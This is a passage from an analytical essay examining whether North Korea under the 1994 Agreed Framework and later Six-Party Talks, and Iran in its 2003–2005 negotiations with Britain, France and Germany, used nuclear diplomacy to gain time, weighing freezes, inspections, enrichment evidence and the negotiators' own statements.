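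Critics objected from the start to how late full inspections would come. Two weeks after the signing, Plunk (1994) estimated in *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that North Korea could delay special inspections for at least five years and keep the fuel rods for at least eight. The IAEA expected to need three or four years to finish its inspections once they began. Until then, its inspectors could watch the frozen buildings at Yongbyon but had no right to search for a second programme elsewhere, which made it easier for North Korea to cheat.

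But North Korea may have had other reasons to resist searches. 38 North's *The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (2025) traces the resistance to 1945–47, when the American diplomat Edwin Pauley toured northern Korea to check what Soviet forces were removing. Pauley came away with detailed maps of the region's heavy industry, and American bombers used the maps in the Korean War. Gallucci said in 2003 that the United States had known it could not verify everything and would have to rely on its intelligence agencies to catch cheating.

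### What the programme did under the deal

The plutonium freeze held for eight years. American contractors began sealing the fuel rods in steel cans in April 1996 and finished in April 2000, while IAEA inspectors watched the site. *Breach of Contract in Korea* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 1998) quotes General Henry Shelton, then the most senior American military officer, telling the Senate that the United States had stopped the reprocessing and had inspectors there. Even James Kelly, the diplomat who accused North Korea of cheating, accepted in Senate testimony that it had kept the freeze at its declared plutonium plants (Kelly, 2003).

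North Korea cooperated much less on anything that might have revealed its past nuclear work. According to the chronology in NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, North Korea stopped inspectors from measuring the plutonium in the fuel rods in 1996 and from sampling nuclear waste in 1998. The IAEA reported in 1999 that vital parts of one of the unfinished reactors had been missing since its inspectors first arrived in 1994.

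American intelligence raised one serious false alarm. In 1998 it reported that 15,000 people were digging an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri, 25 kilometres from Yongbyon. After months of argument and an American promise of food aid, American inspectors measured the tunnels in May 1999. They found no nuclear plant and judged the site unsuitable for reprocessing. Inspectors found nothing new on a second visit a year later.

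The uranium programme was real, but nobody outside North Korea knows exactly when it began. Gallucci said it did not exist in 1994. A Congressional Research Service (2003) brief dates it to after 1995. Pakistan, which received North Korean missiles in the late 1990s, reportedly helped. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had started developing a centrifuge programme about two years earlier and had begun buying materials in large quantities in 2001. Sokolski cites a double agent in North Korea's missile programme who claimed that Pakistani engineers arrived in 1994 and centrifuges in 1996. If the double agent was right, North Korea was preparing to break the deal at about the time it signed.

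### The dispute over the 2002 intelligence

The CIA judged in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In October, Kelly had gone to Pyongyang and told officials that the United States knew about the programme. According to the State Department, Kang Sok Ju, the first vice foreign minister, let his colleagues deny it and then admitted it the next day. North Korea later insisted that Kang had only claimed a right to have such a programme.

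Harrison (2005), an American analyst who had visited North Korea eight times, argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that the Bush administration had presented a worst case about the country's uranium enrichment as fact. Harrison agreed that North Korea had tried to buy centrifuge equipment, but found little evidence that it had received much. In 1999 it tried to buy two electrical frequency converters, but a full-scale plant would have needed hundreds. In 2003 European and Egyptian authorities stopped a 22-ton shipment of aluminium tubes, the first part of a 200-ton order. The physicist Richard Garwin calculated that even 1,300 good centrifuges would have to run continuously for three years to make the 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium needed for one simple bomb, and North Korea's electricity supply was unreliable. Harrison thought the North Koreans might have scaled back to a pilot plant,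 or to making low-enriched fuel for the promised reactors.

Later events weakened part of this argument. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a working enrichment plant at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. They said it made reactor fuel, but such a plant could be adapted to make bomb material, and by Garwin's figures that many good centrifuges could produce enough for a simple bomb in about two years. North Korea had clearly overcome the technical obstacles that Harrison described. But we can't infer from the 2010 plant how far the work had got in 2002, because North Korea spent the eight years in between outside the Agreed Framework. Pollack points out that in 2002 North Korea had no operating enrichment plant to declare.

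Harrison and his opponents disagreed less about whether North Korea had broken its word. The Agreed Framework's detailed obligations concerned plutonium, but North Korea had also promised to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned all enrichment plants. Harrison granted that North Korea's enrichment work was therefore a technical violation, even if it wanted only reactor fuel.

### A hundred weapons by 2003?

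Whether North Korea gained time also depends on what it would have built without the deal. The best-known estimate comes from Thomas Hubbard, who had helped to negotiate the deal and later became ambassador to South Korea. In a February 2003 interview for PBS's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*, he said that North Korea might otherwise have produced "as many as 100 nuclear warheads by now". Gallucci gave a similar figure that May. Both had an interest in defending their work, although Hubbard also called the deal a failure because it had not ended the weapons programme.

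Sokolski sets out the assumptions behind an estimate this large. Almost all the plutonium would have come from the two larger reactors, which the CIA expected to produce about 275 kilograms a year together. North Korea would have had to finish both by 2000, then run them for two years at nearly full capacity, 300 days a year. That would have produced 550 kilograms, enough for 110 bombs at 5 kilograms each. At the IAEA's 8 kilograms per bomb, the same plutonium would have made only about 69. If the reactors had also run at only 70% of capacity, the number would have fallen to 48.

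There are good reasons to doubt that North Korea would have finished the reactors in time. Inspectors had found critical parts missing from the smaller reactor, and the larger one still had no outside walls in 2002. The economy was also in steep decline, and Pollack writes that a famine in the mid-1990s probably killed as many as 2.5 million people. Estimates of what the finished reactors could have produced vary. Cirincione and Wolfsthal wrote of enough material for 10 to 12 weapons a year, while Atomic Archive's review of *Going Critical* (2004), the history Gallucci wrote with his colleagues Joel Wit and Daniel Poneman, gives about thirty.

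A more cautious estimate would leave out the two larger reactors. The small one could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so in eight years it might have added 48 kilograms to the 25 to 30 already in the rods. North Korea could have made nine bombs from that total by the IAEA's measure, or about fifteen by Sokolski's. But the rods were still at Yongbyon when the deal collapsed, so the deal only delayed North Korea's access to the plutonium in them. It permanently deprived North Korea of the other 48 kilograms, enough for six to ten bombs, and of whatever the larger reactors would have produced.

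So the deal set North Korea back considerably on the plutonium route, and may have gained it some time on the uranium route. Whether North Korea benefited overall depends largely on what the United States would otherwise have done. If Clinton had bombed Yongbyon in 1994, North Korea would have lost its reactors and perhaps fought a ruinous war, so a freeze was a small sacrifice to keep what it had. If Washington would only have imposed sanctions, the bargain looks worse for North Korea. Gallucci doubted that sanctions could have stopped the programme, particularly without full Chinese support.

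### A plan, a hedge or a sincere deal?

Plunk thought there was "ample reason to suspect" that North Korea had signed simply to buy time, keep its nuclear capabilities and collect benefits from the West. The main evidence was that it had delayed inspections under the NPT for years and had carried out neither of two agreements it made with South Korea in 1992. Plunk warned that it could stall over reactor designs and other details while keeping the ability to resume the programme. An American intelligence report of March 1995, which NTI describes, predicted that North Korea would continue developing weapons, and would allow its known programme to be dismantled only if it had secretly found another source of bomb material.

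The secret enrichment work fits that forecast well. Gallucci (2025) later came closer to this view in *The U.S. Failure to Disarm North Korea*, a review of a book by Wit. He wrote that North Korea had constantly and secretly worked towards a weapon while it remained in the NPT and entered "protracted negotiations" with the United States. He wrote that its aim in those negotiations was "ostensibly" to get as much as it could for giving up its weapons.

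But a state that only wanted time would probably have taken better care of its two unfinished reactors. They were by far North Korea's best route to a large arsenal, and it let them decay. A North Korean official told Hecker in 2010 that they had become "heaps of scrap metal", according to Lawrence's *Normalization by Other Means* (2020). North Korea never resumed building them, even after the deal collapsed. It may not have expected them to rot so badly, or it may have lacked the money to finish them anyway, but their loss still counts against the view that it was only stalling.

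According to *Missed Opportunities With North Korea*, Squassoni's (2023) review of Hecker's book *Hinge Points*, Hecker argues that North Korea pursued two policies at once: it always developed nuclear weapons for security, while also trying to trade them for economic and security gains. On this account, enrichment was a hedge in case the United States did not keep its promises. History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* gives a chronology that supports this view. North Korea threatened in 1997 to abandon the deal because the United States was late, and began seeking enrichment technology soon afterwards.

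That sequence would be persuasive if the start date were certain, but estimates of when the programme began range from 1994 to 2000. Even an early start could have been a hedge. A government that distrusted Washington might have begun the programme on the day it signed and still been willing to trade both programmes away for the reactors and normal relations. Neither arrived, so nobody could test this.

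Lawrence goes further and argues that both sides sincerely wanted the deal. North Korea first proposed exchanging its reactors for Western ones in June 1993, and a month later offered to dismantle its entire plutonium complex in stages. If it had only wanted energy aid, it could have asked for coal- or oil-fired power stations, which were cheaper, quicker to build and better suited to its grid. Lawrence thinks it wanted light-water reactors because they would bind the United States and its allies to a lasting relationship. Building the reactor accounts for about 70% of the cost of nuclear power, so the consortium would have had to spend most of the money early and would then have had a stake in keeping the reactors running. North Korea would have depended on foreign fuel and expertise. State Department analysts at the time noticed a dispute in Pyongyang between conservatives who feared that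 dependence and realists who wanted an opening to the West.

Lawrence's theory explains why a poor country with a weak grid insisted on nuclear reactors, an awkward form of aid. It also shows how the two sides tried to solve the commitment problem, which was that neither trusted the other to keep its side of the deal once it had what it wanted. But a slow reactor project would also have suited a state that wanted to buy time, because the inspections could not begin until the project was well advanced. Nuclear power may also have mattered as a symbol. 38 North describes it as a symbol of modernity and strength for North Korea since Kim Il Sung's time.

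Without North Korean records of the decision, we can't rule out any of these readings, but mixed motives seem the most likely. North Korea gave up a lot by keeping the freeze for eight years, which is hard to explain if the deal was only a trick. But it also worked on a second route to the bomb and withheld evidence of its past nuclear work. Its officials may not have had a single plan, since American analysts observed an argument among them in Pyongyang.

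### Washington and Seoul were also waiting

The United States was slow to carry out its side of the deal. KEDO's builders started clearing the ground for the reactors in late 1996, began excavation in August 2001, and poured the first concrete in August 2002, a few months before the deal collapsed. By then the first reactor was not expected before 2008, five years after the target date. North Korea complained repeatedly, and warned in February and June 2001 that the delays endangered the deal.

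Fuel oil was a smaller and simpler obligation, but some of it also came late because Congress was reluctant to pay. In October 1998 Congress balked at $35 million for the shipments, when South Korea had already agreed to pay about 70% of the reactors' $4.6 billion cost and Japan another $1 billion. Cirincione and Wolfsthal put total American spending up to then at about $134 million. The administration did not substantially ease economic sanctions until June 2000. Hubbard said that as a negotiator he had expected it to lift more sanctions, and to do so sooner.

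American politics explains much of this delay. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them regarded the deal as appeasement. History News Network quotes Gallucci as saying that critics in Congress and the press led the administration to take "the minimum interpretation" of its promise on sanctions. North Korea also made the deal harder to defend. It rejected South Korean reactors at first, which delayed the supply contract until December 1995, and repeatedly blocked American plans for a liaison office in Pyongyang. In August 1998 it fired a long-range missile over Japan, and Congress then cut the money for fuel oil.

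Some people on the stronger side also hoped to benefit from delay. According to Wit, a member of the American negotiating team, the South Korean president Kim Young Sam repeatedly urged Washington to wait because North Korea would surely collapse. History News Network adds that some American officials, though not the negotiators, told reporters and members of Congress not to worry about the cost of the deal. These officials expected the regime to fall before the United States had to carry out its promises.

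The belief that North Korea would collapse was understandable. The country had lost its Soviet subsidies, its people were starving, and Hubbard estimated that its economy had shrunk by about 5% a year. A reactor due in 2003 was easy to promise in 1994 if you expected North Korea to be gone by then. So while Plunk accused North Korea of signing to gain time, some officials in Washington and Seoul were treating the same agreement as a way to wait for the country's collapse, wrongly expecting the delay to benefit their side.

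Some Clinton administration officials expected North Korea to collapse, but they did not control the policy, so their expectation doesn't prove that the administration negotiated in bad faith. William Perry, a former defence secretary, persuaded the administration in 1999 to seek a broader settlement, and by late 2000 some of its officials thought they were close to an agreement on missiles. Clinton decided in December that the deal was too uncertain to justify a trip to Pyongyang, and left office a few weeks later.

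### Six-Party Talks without a freeze

President George W. Bush came to office much more sceptical of the deal. In January 2002 he called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and after Kelly's visit that October the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the enrichment intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the Agreed Framework. In December North Korea said it would restart its reactor, and then expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT in January 2003.

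The Bush administration refused to negotiate one-on-one with North Korea. The Six-Party Talks, which also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, opened in Beijing in August 2003. In May, Gallucci had proposed that Washington repeat his conditions from the 1990s, with the reactor off and inspectors present, but the talks began without those conditions. Unlike in the 1990s, nothing stopped the plutonium programme during the talks.

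The Arms Control Association's *Deconstructed* records that North Korea restarted the reactor and announced it had finished reprocessing the stored rods. When Hecker first visited Yongbyon, in January 2004, his hosts showed him a small amount of plutonium metal in a jar. In September 2005 the six governments agreed on a joint statement of principles, but the agreement soon broke down, partly over whether North Korea could have civilian nuclear power. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, but the explosion was much smaller than a successful bomb should produce.

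Four months later the six governments reached a deal that closed Yongbyon again. A commentary in Time complained that the deal only returned the United States to the position it had abandoned in 2002, and that North Korea had used "the past five years of wrangling" to expand its arsenal. This second freeze was shorter than the first. North Korea shut the reactor and the reprocessing plant, partly disabled them and let inspectors return, but the talks failed at the end of Bush's presidency over how to verify its past plutonium production. In April 2009 North Korea launched a satellite. After the UN Security Council condemned the launch, it expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and carried out a second nuclear test in May.

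| | 1994–2002 | 2003–2006 | 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Frequent talks on reactors and missiles | Intermittent Six-Party Talks | Six-Party Talks on disablement and verification |
| Yongbyon reactor | Shut, with inspectors present | Running, with no inspectors | Shut and partly disabled, with inspectors present |
| Plutonium in the stored rods | Still in the rods | North Korea announced that it had extracted it | Already extracted |
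| Uranium | Secret purchases and development | No inspections | No freeze on enrichment |
| Nuclear tests | None | One, in October 2006 | None |

Talks alone did little to restrain North Korea, but inspectors at Yongbyon could at least confirm that the plants they watched were idle. The clearest example of the difference is the 8,000 fuel rods. North Korea left the plutonium in them for eight years under the freeze and extracted it after the freeze ended. Neither freeze covered uranium, so the freezes may also have encouraged North Korea to put more effort into enrichment.

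American policy changed at the same time, so the difference cannot all be credited to the freeze. Under Clinton, North Korea received oil and could hope for two reactors and normal relations. Under Bush, it lost the oil, was called part of an "axis of evil", and saw the United States invade Iraq. It may therefore have wanted a bomb more urgently in 2003 than in 1994, and been less willing to accept a freeze. By 2003 it also had a large stock of plutonium within easy reach.

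It is also unclear whether the Six-Party Talks gave North Korea much extra time. By May 2003, three months before the first round, its officials had both claimed and denied that they were reprocessing the rods, and Gallucci said that Washington did not know which was true. An American attack looked unlikely with or without talks. Gallucci noted that the United States didn't know where the enrichment plant was, that South Korea would probably oppose a strike, and that a war could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The talks may have helped North Korea put off harsher sanctions, but much of the danger came from the months in 2003 when it had neither a deal nor serious negotiations.

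The case for deliberate delay is stronger for 2009. Hecker visited North Korea soon after Barack Obama became president and concluded that its leaders had set a trap in which they would launch a satellite, provoke new sanctions and use them to justify another nuclear test. The first test had gone badly, so their scientists had a good technical reason to want a second. If Hecker was right, North Korea had stopped looking for an early settlement by then, whatever it had wanted in 1994.

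Hecker nevertheless blames Washington for several of the lost opportunities. His first "hinge point", a moment when a different decision might have changed the outcome, came in October 2002, when the United States decided to abandon the Agreed Framework rather than use it to resolve the dispute over enrichment. It gave up a working limit on plutonium because it had found a uranium programme that was probably years from producing a bomb. Sokolski had argued that the limit was worth less than it seemed, since enrichment could give North Korea a considerable arsenal by 2009 even if the limit held. That forecast relied on the more alarming estimates of enrichment, while North Korea could extract the plutonium in its spent fuel rods within months.

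Wit's later book *Fallout* (2025) also describes a long series of American mistakes, though he gives North Korea part of the blame. *North Korea's Place on the Chessboard* (2026), a review for Sino-NK by Rob York of the research institute Pacific Forum, cites Wit's remark that North Korea's behaviour created a "negative feedback loop" in which Americans came to believe they couldn't trust it. York thinks Wit still makes North Korea look more reliable than it was. He points to a 2012 deal that quickly collapsed. North Korea agreed to suspend tests in return for food aid, then attempted another satellite launch within weeks.

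### The summits of 2018 and 2019

Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in 2011, suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests before he met President Donald Trump in Singapore in June 2018. Their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal. Reviews of *Fallout* give different reasons for the failure. 38 North reports that Kim offered the whole Yongbyon site but refused to give up a second enrichment plant elsewhere, while York's review says he repeatedly refused to dismantle Yongbyon itself in return for sanctions relief. By then North Korea had far more to protect than in 1994. Hecker estimated that by the end of Obama's presidency it had enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about twenty-five weapons. The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2026) described its weapons as advanced and able to strike cities in the continental United States.

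## Did Iran use its talks with Europe in 2003–2005 to buy time?

Iran's aims in its talks with Britain, France and Germany are better documented than North Korea's in the Agreed Framework, which historians have to infer. Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later published a speech explaining his strategy, and parts of it sound like an admission that Iran was buying time. Iran did gain time, mainly by keeping its case away from the UN Security Council while it finished the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. But its centrifuges stood idle for more than two years, and in 2005 it offered a settlement that the Europeans turned down.

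### From Natanz to the Security Council

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared to the IAEA. At one of them, Natanz, Iran was building plants to enrich uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, visited in February 2003 and saw a small, nearly finished pilot plant and a much larger plant still under construction. His June 2003 report appears in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's document collection *Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2005). Iran had also failed to report 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds it received in 1991, including a tonne of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

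In September 2003 the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's past nuclear work. Rouhani later said that a complete account would give the board grounds to refer Iran to the Security Council, which could impose sanctions, while an incomplete one would breach the board's resolution. Concealment had also stopped working, because China and Russia had told the IAEA what they had sold to Iran, and the agency had obtained a student's dissertation about a secret test in Tehran.

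Iran's leaders invited the British, French and German foreign ministers to Tehran. In a joint statement on 21 October 2003, Iran promised to cooperate fully with the IAEA, suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to Rouhani, the ministers promised in return to resist American pressure to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. They kept that promise in November, when the United States pressed for a referral with support from Australia, South Korea and Japan.

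A further understanding, reached in Brussels in February 2004, broke down that summer. Under the Paris Agreement, which took effect on 15 November 2004, the two sides were to negotiate a lasting arrangement while Iran's suspension continued. In March 2005 Iran offered to limit its enrichment, but the Europeans did not accept. Iran began feeding uranium into the Isfahan plant on 8 August, according to the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statements on Iran* (2005). In September the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement. In January 2006 Iran announced that it was also ending its suspension of enrichment, and in February the board reported Iran to the Security Council.

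### What each suspension covered

The Tehran statement left the IAEA to define enrichment. Peter Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA at the time, writes in *Did Hassan Rouhani Dupe Europe in 2003?* that the Europeans hoped for a definition broad enough to stop work at Isfahan, but ElBaradei chose a narrow one. It covered building an enrichment plant, putting nuclear material into one, and installing, testing and running centrifuges, but not making centrifuges or converting uranium into gas.

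| Agreement | What Iran suspended | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran, October 2003 | Installing and running centrifuges; building enrichment plants | Finish, test and start the Isfahan plant; make and assemble centrifuges |
| Brussels, February 2004 | Also making centrifuge parts and assembling them | Finish, test and start the Isfahan plant |
| Paris, November 2004 | All of this, plus importing centrifuges or their parts, and any tests or production at a conversion plant | Keep the plant and the centrifuges it had already built |

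The Brussels understanding lasted about four months. In the extracts in The Iran Primer, Rouhani says the Europeans had promised to take Iran's case off the board's agenda in June 2004. They failed to, which he blamed on American opposition, an outcry from other countries and the start of activity at Isfahan. Iran then resumed making parts and assembling centrifuges.

Jenkins says the Europeans tried to close these gaps as soon as they could, but they needed thirteen months to get Iran's agreement. Any technical advantage Iran gained by using the talks as cover must therefore have come mostly between October 2003 and November 2004. On 29 November 2004 ElBaradei told the board that Iran was fully carrying out the suspension it had agreed in Paris.

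### When Rouhani spoke

The date of Rouhani's speech shows which of these suspensions he was describing, but sources disagree about it. The Iran Primer puts the speech in mid-2005, shortly before he resigned. *Iran*, a 2006 article from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), also puts it in 2005. The monitoring website Iran Watch dates it 1 November 2004 (Rowhani 2004). Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, argues for October or November 2004.

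The earlier date is almost certainly right. Rouhani ends the speech by saying that the call to prayer has sounded and everyone must get ready to break the fast, so he was speaking during Ramadan. In 2004 Ramadan ran from 15 October to 14 November. In 2005 it began in October, after the Tehran journal Rahbord had published the speech in its 30 September issue. Rouhani also contrasts Europe "last year" with a European Union that now includes the ten countries that joined in May 2004.

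He was therefore speaking in the last weeks before the Paris Agreement took effect, and he was arguing for another round of talks. He was describing a period when Iran could legitimately work on Isfahan, not its behaviour under the Paris suspension, which had not started yet.

Rouhani published the speech in a journal he edited, about eleven months after giving it. By then Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, had become president, and Rouhani had lost his post. Kane suggests that its publication was part of a quarrel between the pragmatists who had run the talks and the new government, which favoured confrontation.

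### What Rouhani said the talks achieved

Rouhani was speaking to the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, which sets policy on culture, education and research, with President Mohammad Khatami present. He told them that Isfahan still had "a long way to go" when the talks began, and that Iran could now turn uranium concentrate into the gas used in centrifuges. According to Kane, he said Iran had gone from about 150 centrifuges to about 500 and could raise the number to 1,000. If Iran ended the suspension, it could have uranium enriched to 3.5% within a few months.

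He also said that Iran would gain time even if further talks failed. After a few months of negotiating it would, at worst, be back where it had started, but a referral that might otherwise come in November would come a year later. In the meantime Iran could prepare public opinion, work on the technology and settle its legal disputes with the IAEA. Officials had been meeting since 2003 to prepare the economy for sanctions, and had found they could not do it in six months.

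His longer-term argument fits the theory that a state that is behind gets better terms as it catches up. The world had not wanted Brazil to have the nuclear fuel cycle (the ability to make its own reactor fuel) or Pakistan to have a bomb, he said, but it had learned to work with both once they succeeded. Iran's problem, he said, was that it was still "standing at the threshold". Europe was offering to support Iran's entry to the World Trade Organization, negotiate a trade agreement, and invest in aviation, farming, oil and gas, but he said all of this would take a long time and bring no immediate benefit.

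Hossein Mousavian, another senior member of the negotiating team, made a similar claim on Iranian television in August 2005. He said the talks with Europe had gained Iran a year, in which it had completed Isfahan.

The speech became famous abroad as an admission of fraud. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Iran had "duped" the Europeans and that Rouhani had boasted about it to leading Muslim clerics. Kane concluded more cautiously that the speech supported the cynical view that Iran negotiated mainly to gain time. When Iranians elected Rouhani president, Tull and Stricker (2013) took the same lesson from the speech. In *Can Rouhani Deliver a Nuclear Deal?*, they advised Western governments to expect him to use any negotiations to buy time, although they also thought he would at least try to make a deal.

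### How far to believe him

The line most useful to Rouhani's accusers, that Iran suspended work only where it had no technical problems, may not be his own claim. The Iran Primer and Kane both present it as his, but RFE/RL presents it as a conclusion the Europeans came to over time. A longer version of the passage on the quotation website Quotewise continues, "This is what they are saying now in their negotiations." If that wording is accurate, Rouhani was repeating a European complaint, though he immediately went on to describe how Iran had finished the Isfahan plant during the suspension, which somewhat supports the complaint.

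Taken literally, the claim is also wrong. The Tehran statement stopped Iran from running centrifuges, which was the work it most needed to practise. Running them is harder than making the gas that goes into them, and Iran had not mastered it. In Arms Control Wonk (2006), an official close to the IAEA's investigation discusses the roughly 1,300 centrifuges that Iran had by then set up at Natanz. According to the agency's technical assessment, "a large number of the machines might fail" if Iran started them quickly.

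Rouhani also had good reason to exaggerate. According to a 2005 analysis by MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East, hardliners accused the negotiators of making real concessions in return for promises, and members of parliament jeered at him when he defended the talks. Kane notes that Rouhani regularly said in public that the suspension was temporary and the programme peaceful, but he left both points out of a speech meant to show that the talks were not slowing the programme.

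He even claimed that Iran had lost nothing by making the main concessions. Its leaders had already decided to sign the Additional Protocol, report their past activities and suspend part of the fuel programme, he said, and would have done so without the Europeans. If that is true, Iran got Europe's protection in exchange for steps it was going to take anyway. But this is also a convenient claim to make to people who think you have given too much away. Without the minutes of those meetings, it is hard to know how firm the decision was.

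Rouhani gave higher centrifuge figures in later years. In a television interview during the 2013 election campaign, the interviewer suggested that he had suspended the nuclear programme. Rouhani replied that Iran had 150 centrifuges when he took over the negotiations and about 1,700 when he left in August 2005. But in the autumn of 2004 he had claimed about 500, and the Paris Agreement banned any further manufacture or assembly from mid-November. Iran could have produced 1,200 more in those few weeks only if it already had most of the parts. More probably, he was counting machines differently or exaggerating for voters.

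Alongside the boasts in his speech, Rouhani told the council that Iran and Europe distrusted each other equally, and that both might end up accepting less than they wanted. He was not very optimistic about a settlement, but he said he had not given up hope. He was also fairly open about Iran's progress. In December 2004 he said on Iranian television that the country had obtained the fuel cycle, according to MEMRI's *Secretary of the Iranian National Security Council, Hasan Rouhani* (2004), a translation by an American group that monitors Middle Eastern media.

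### Did he deceive the Europeans?

Jenkins denies that Iran used the talks to buy time. The Tehran statement allowed Iran to complete the Isfahan plant because of how ElBaradei defined the suspension. The Europeans knew what his definition left out and set about renegotiating because of it. When Iran restarted the plant in 2005, they thought it had gone back on its side of the bargain, but they did not consider this dishonest, since Rouhani had never promised to suspend work permanently. According to the United States Studies Centre's *A thaw in the US-Persian cold war*, other Western diplomats who dealt with Rouhani described him as reliable and a man of his word.

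These witnesses also have an interest, since diplomats don't like to admit they were fooled. But the documents support Jenkins on the main point. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, wrote in his January 2005 preface to the British collection that Iran had suspended its work voluntarily and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed such work for peaceful purposes. The Europeans had accepted a suspension "as defined by the IAEA" in Tehran before they knew the definition, and Iran took full advantage of this careless drafting.

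Iran had deceived the IAEA in earlier years. By November 2003 it had admitted to producing small amounts of enriched uranium and separating a little plutonium without reporting either, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003). Rouhani said Iran had never lied to inspectors but had sometimes failed to tell them things "in a timely manner". In one case, Iran did not tell the IAEA about its designs for an advanced centrifuge. The IAEA learned about them after Libya gave up its own programme and exposed the dealer who had supplied both countries. Rouhani called this a serious blow to the talks.

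### What Europe gained

The Europeans also benefited from this period. Inspectors could use the wider powers of the Additional Protocol from late 2003 until the referral, and Straw wrote that they had obtained a good picture of many of Iran's past activities. By September 2005 the inspectors had established that traces of highly enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop had probably arrived on imported equipment. The centrifuges at Natanz stayed idle throughout. Europe also avoided, for a while, another confrontation in the Middle East just after the invasion of Iraq. According to MERIP, both sides worried about such a confrontation in 2003.

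Work on the weapon itself may also have stopped. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted a covert weapons programme in late 2003, around the time of the Tehran statement. François Nicoullaud, then France's ambassador in Tehran, recalled conversations with Iranian officials that suggest the work was less organised than that. Truthout's *Ex-Envoy’s Account Clarifies Iran’s 2003 Nuclear Decision* reads them as evidence that Iran had no such programme to halt, and that Rouhani had not known what weapons-related research was going on. Even if the American conclusion is right, fear of attack after the fall of Baghdad may have contributed more to the halt than the talks did.

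The Paris Agreement of November 2004 changed which side gained from delay. Under the earlier Tehran statement, Iran could keep working on Isfahan while it negotiated. After the Paris Agreement, Isfahan produced nothing and Iran built no centrifuges while the talks continued. RFE/RL reported at the time that Rouhani had announced the suspension would last as long as the talks did. Accordingly, the Europeans, who had hurried to renegotiate in 2004, let Iran's deadlines pass in 2005.

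### The offer of March 2005

Iran made its most detailed offer in March 2005, after months of deadlock. MERIP lists the terms, which the Iranian newspaper Sharq published that August. Iran would enrich uranium only to the low levels that reactors need, limit how much it enriched, and turn all the enriched uranium into fuel rods, which cannot be enriched further. It would start with a limited number of centrifuges at Natanz and expand in stages. It would not extract plutonium from used fuel, and it would allow IAEA inspectors to be present permanently at its conversion and enrichment sites.

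The Europeans wanted Iran to give up making fuel altogether. The Paris Agreement had called for "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful, which Iran took to mean inspections and limits and the Europeans took to mean that Iran would have no fuel plants. The Europeans did not answer the March offer by Iran's midsummer deadline. According to MERIP, they were probably waiting for the presidential election in June, hoping that former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would win and be more willing to make a deal. Ahmadinejad won instead. Rouhani then withdrew the March offer in a letter to the three countries' ambassadors, according to an official of Iran's atomic energy organisation in a television clip translated by MEMRI.

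In early August the Europeans made their own proposal. Iran would give up everything except light-water reactors, buy its fuel abroad, and promise never to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return the Europeans offered trade, help with nuclear power and limited security assurances. Iran rejected the proposal and restarted Isfahan, with IAEA cameras in place.

Jenkins considers the refusal of the March offer the essential cause of the breakdown, because it led Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, to think the Europeans wanted the suspension to be indefinite. Jenkins has given two different accounts of what the Europeans understood. In Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012), he says that in March 2005 they had not fully realised that Iran would refuse to give up enrichment, and believed that good enough incentives and the threat of the Security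 Council would make it give in. A year later he wrote that they knew "full well" that Khamenei had never intended to concede an indefinite suspension. The earlier account fits their behaviour better, since they would have had little reason to wait for Rafsanjani if they thought no Iranian leader could agree.

The March offer is the best evidence that Iran was not only stalling, because a state that only wanted time would have had little reason to propose permanent inspectors at its most sensitive plants. But the offer would also have let Iran practise enriching uranium, the one skill it still lacked. Rouhani had told the council that a country able to enrich uranium to about 3.5% could also enrich it to about 90%. Inspectors could have seen whether Iran was diverting uranium, but they could not have stopped its engineers from learning, and the plan allowed the number of centrifuges to grow.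 The Europeans could reasonably suspect that Iran was asking them to approve the enrichment programme it had been trying to gain time for.

Whether Iran was stalling therefore depends on whether the other side could have accepted limited enrichment. If so, Iran was bargaining hard for achievable terms; if not, it did not intend to conclude the talks on any terms available, though the same could be said of the Europeans. In 2005 it was not obvious, even to the governments involved, whether such a settlement was possible. The interim deal of 2013 left Iran enriching under limits, which suggests that such terms were possible, but by then Iran had a far larger programme and was harder to refuse.

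### Would Washington have made a difference?

The United States did not take part in the talks, but it pressed for a referral and opposed any Iranian enrichment. Iran International reported that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told Vladimir Putin in a meeting that Iran's ability to reprocess and enrich "could be turned to a military program". Putin replied that an immediate referral would push Iran to take "the North Korean route".

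Europe's offers were weaker because the United States was not part of the talks. The United States imposed the economic sanctions that hurt Iran most, so European trade could not make up for them. Britain and France could promise, with exceptions, not to use their nuclear weapons against Iran. But Iran feared an attack by the United States or Israel, and the European proposal of August 2005 did not mention either country. The United States had also spent years pressing Russia and China not to sell Iran nuclear technology, which gave Iranian officials an argument for not depending on foreign fuel. Russia did agree in February 2005 to supply fuel for Iran's reactor at Bushehr, over American objections.

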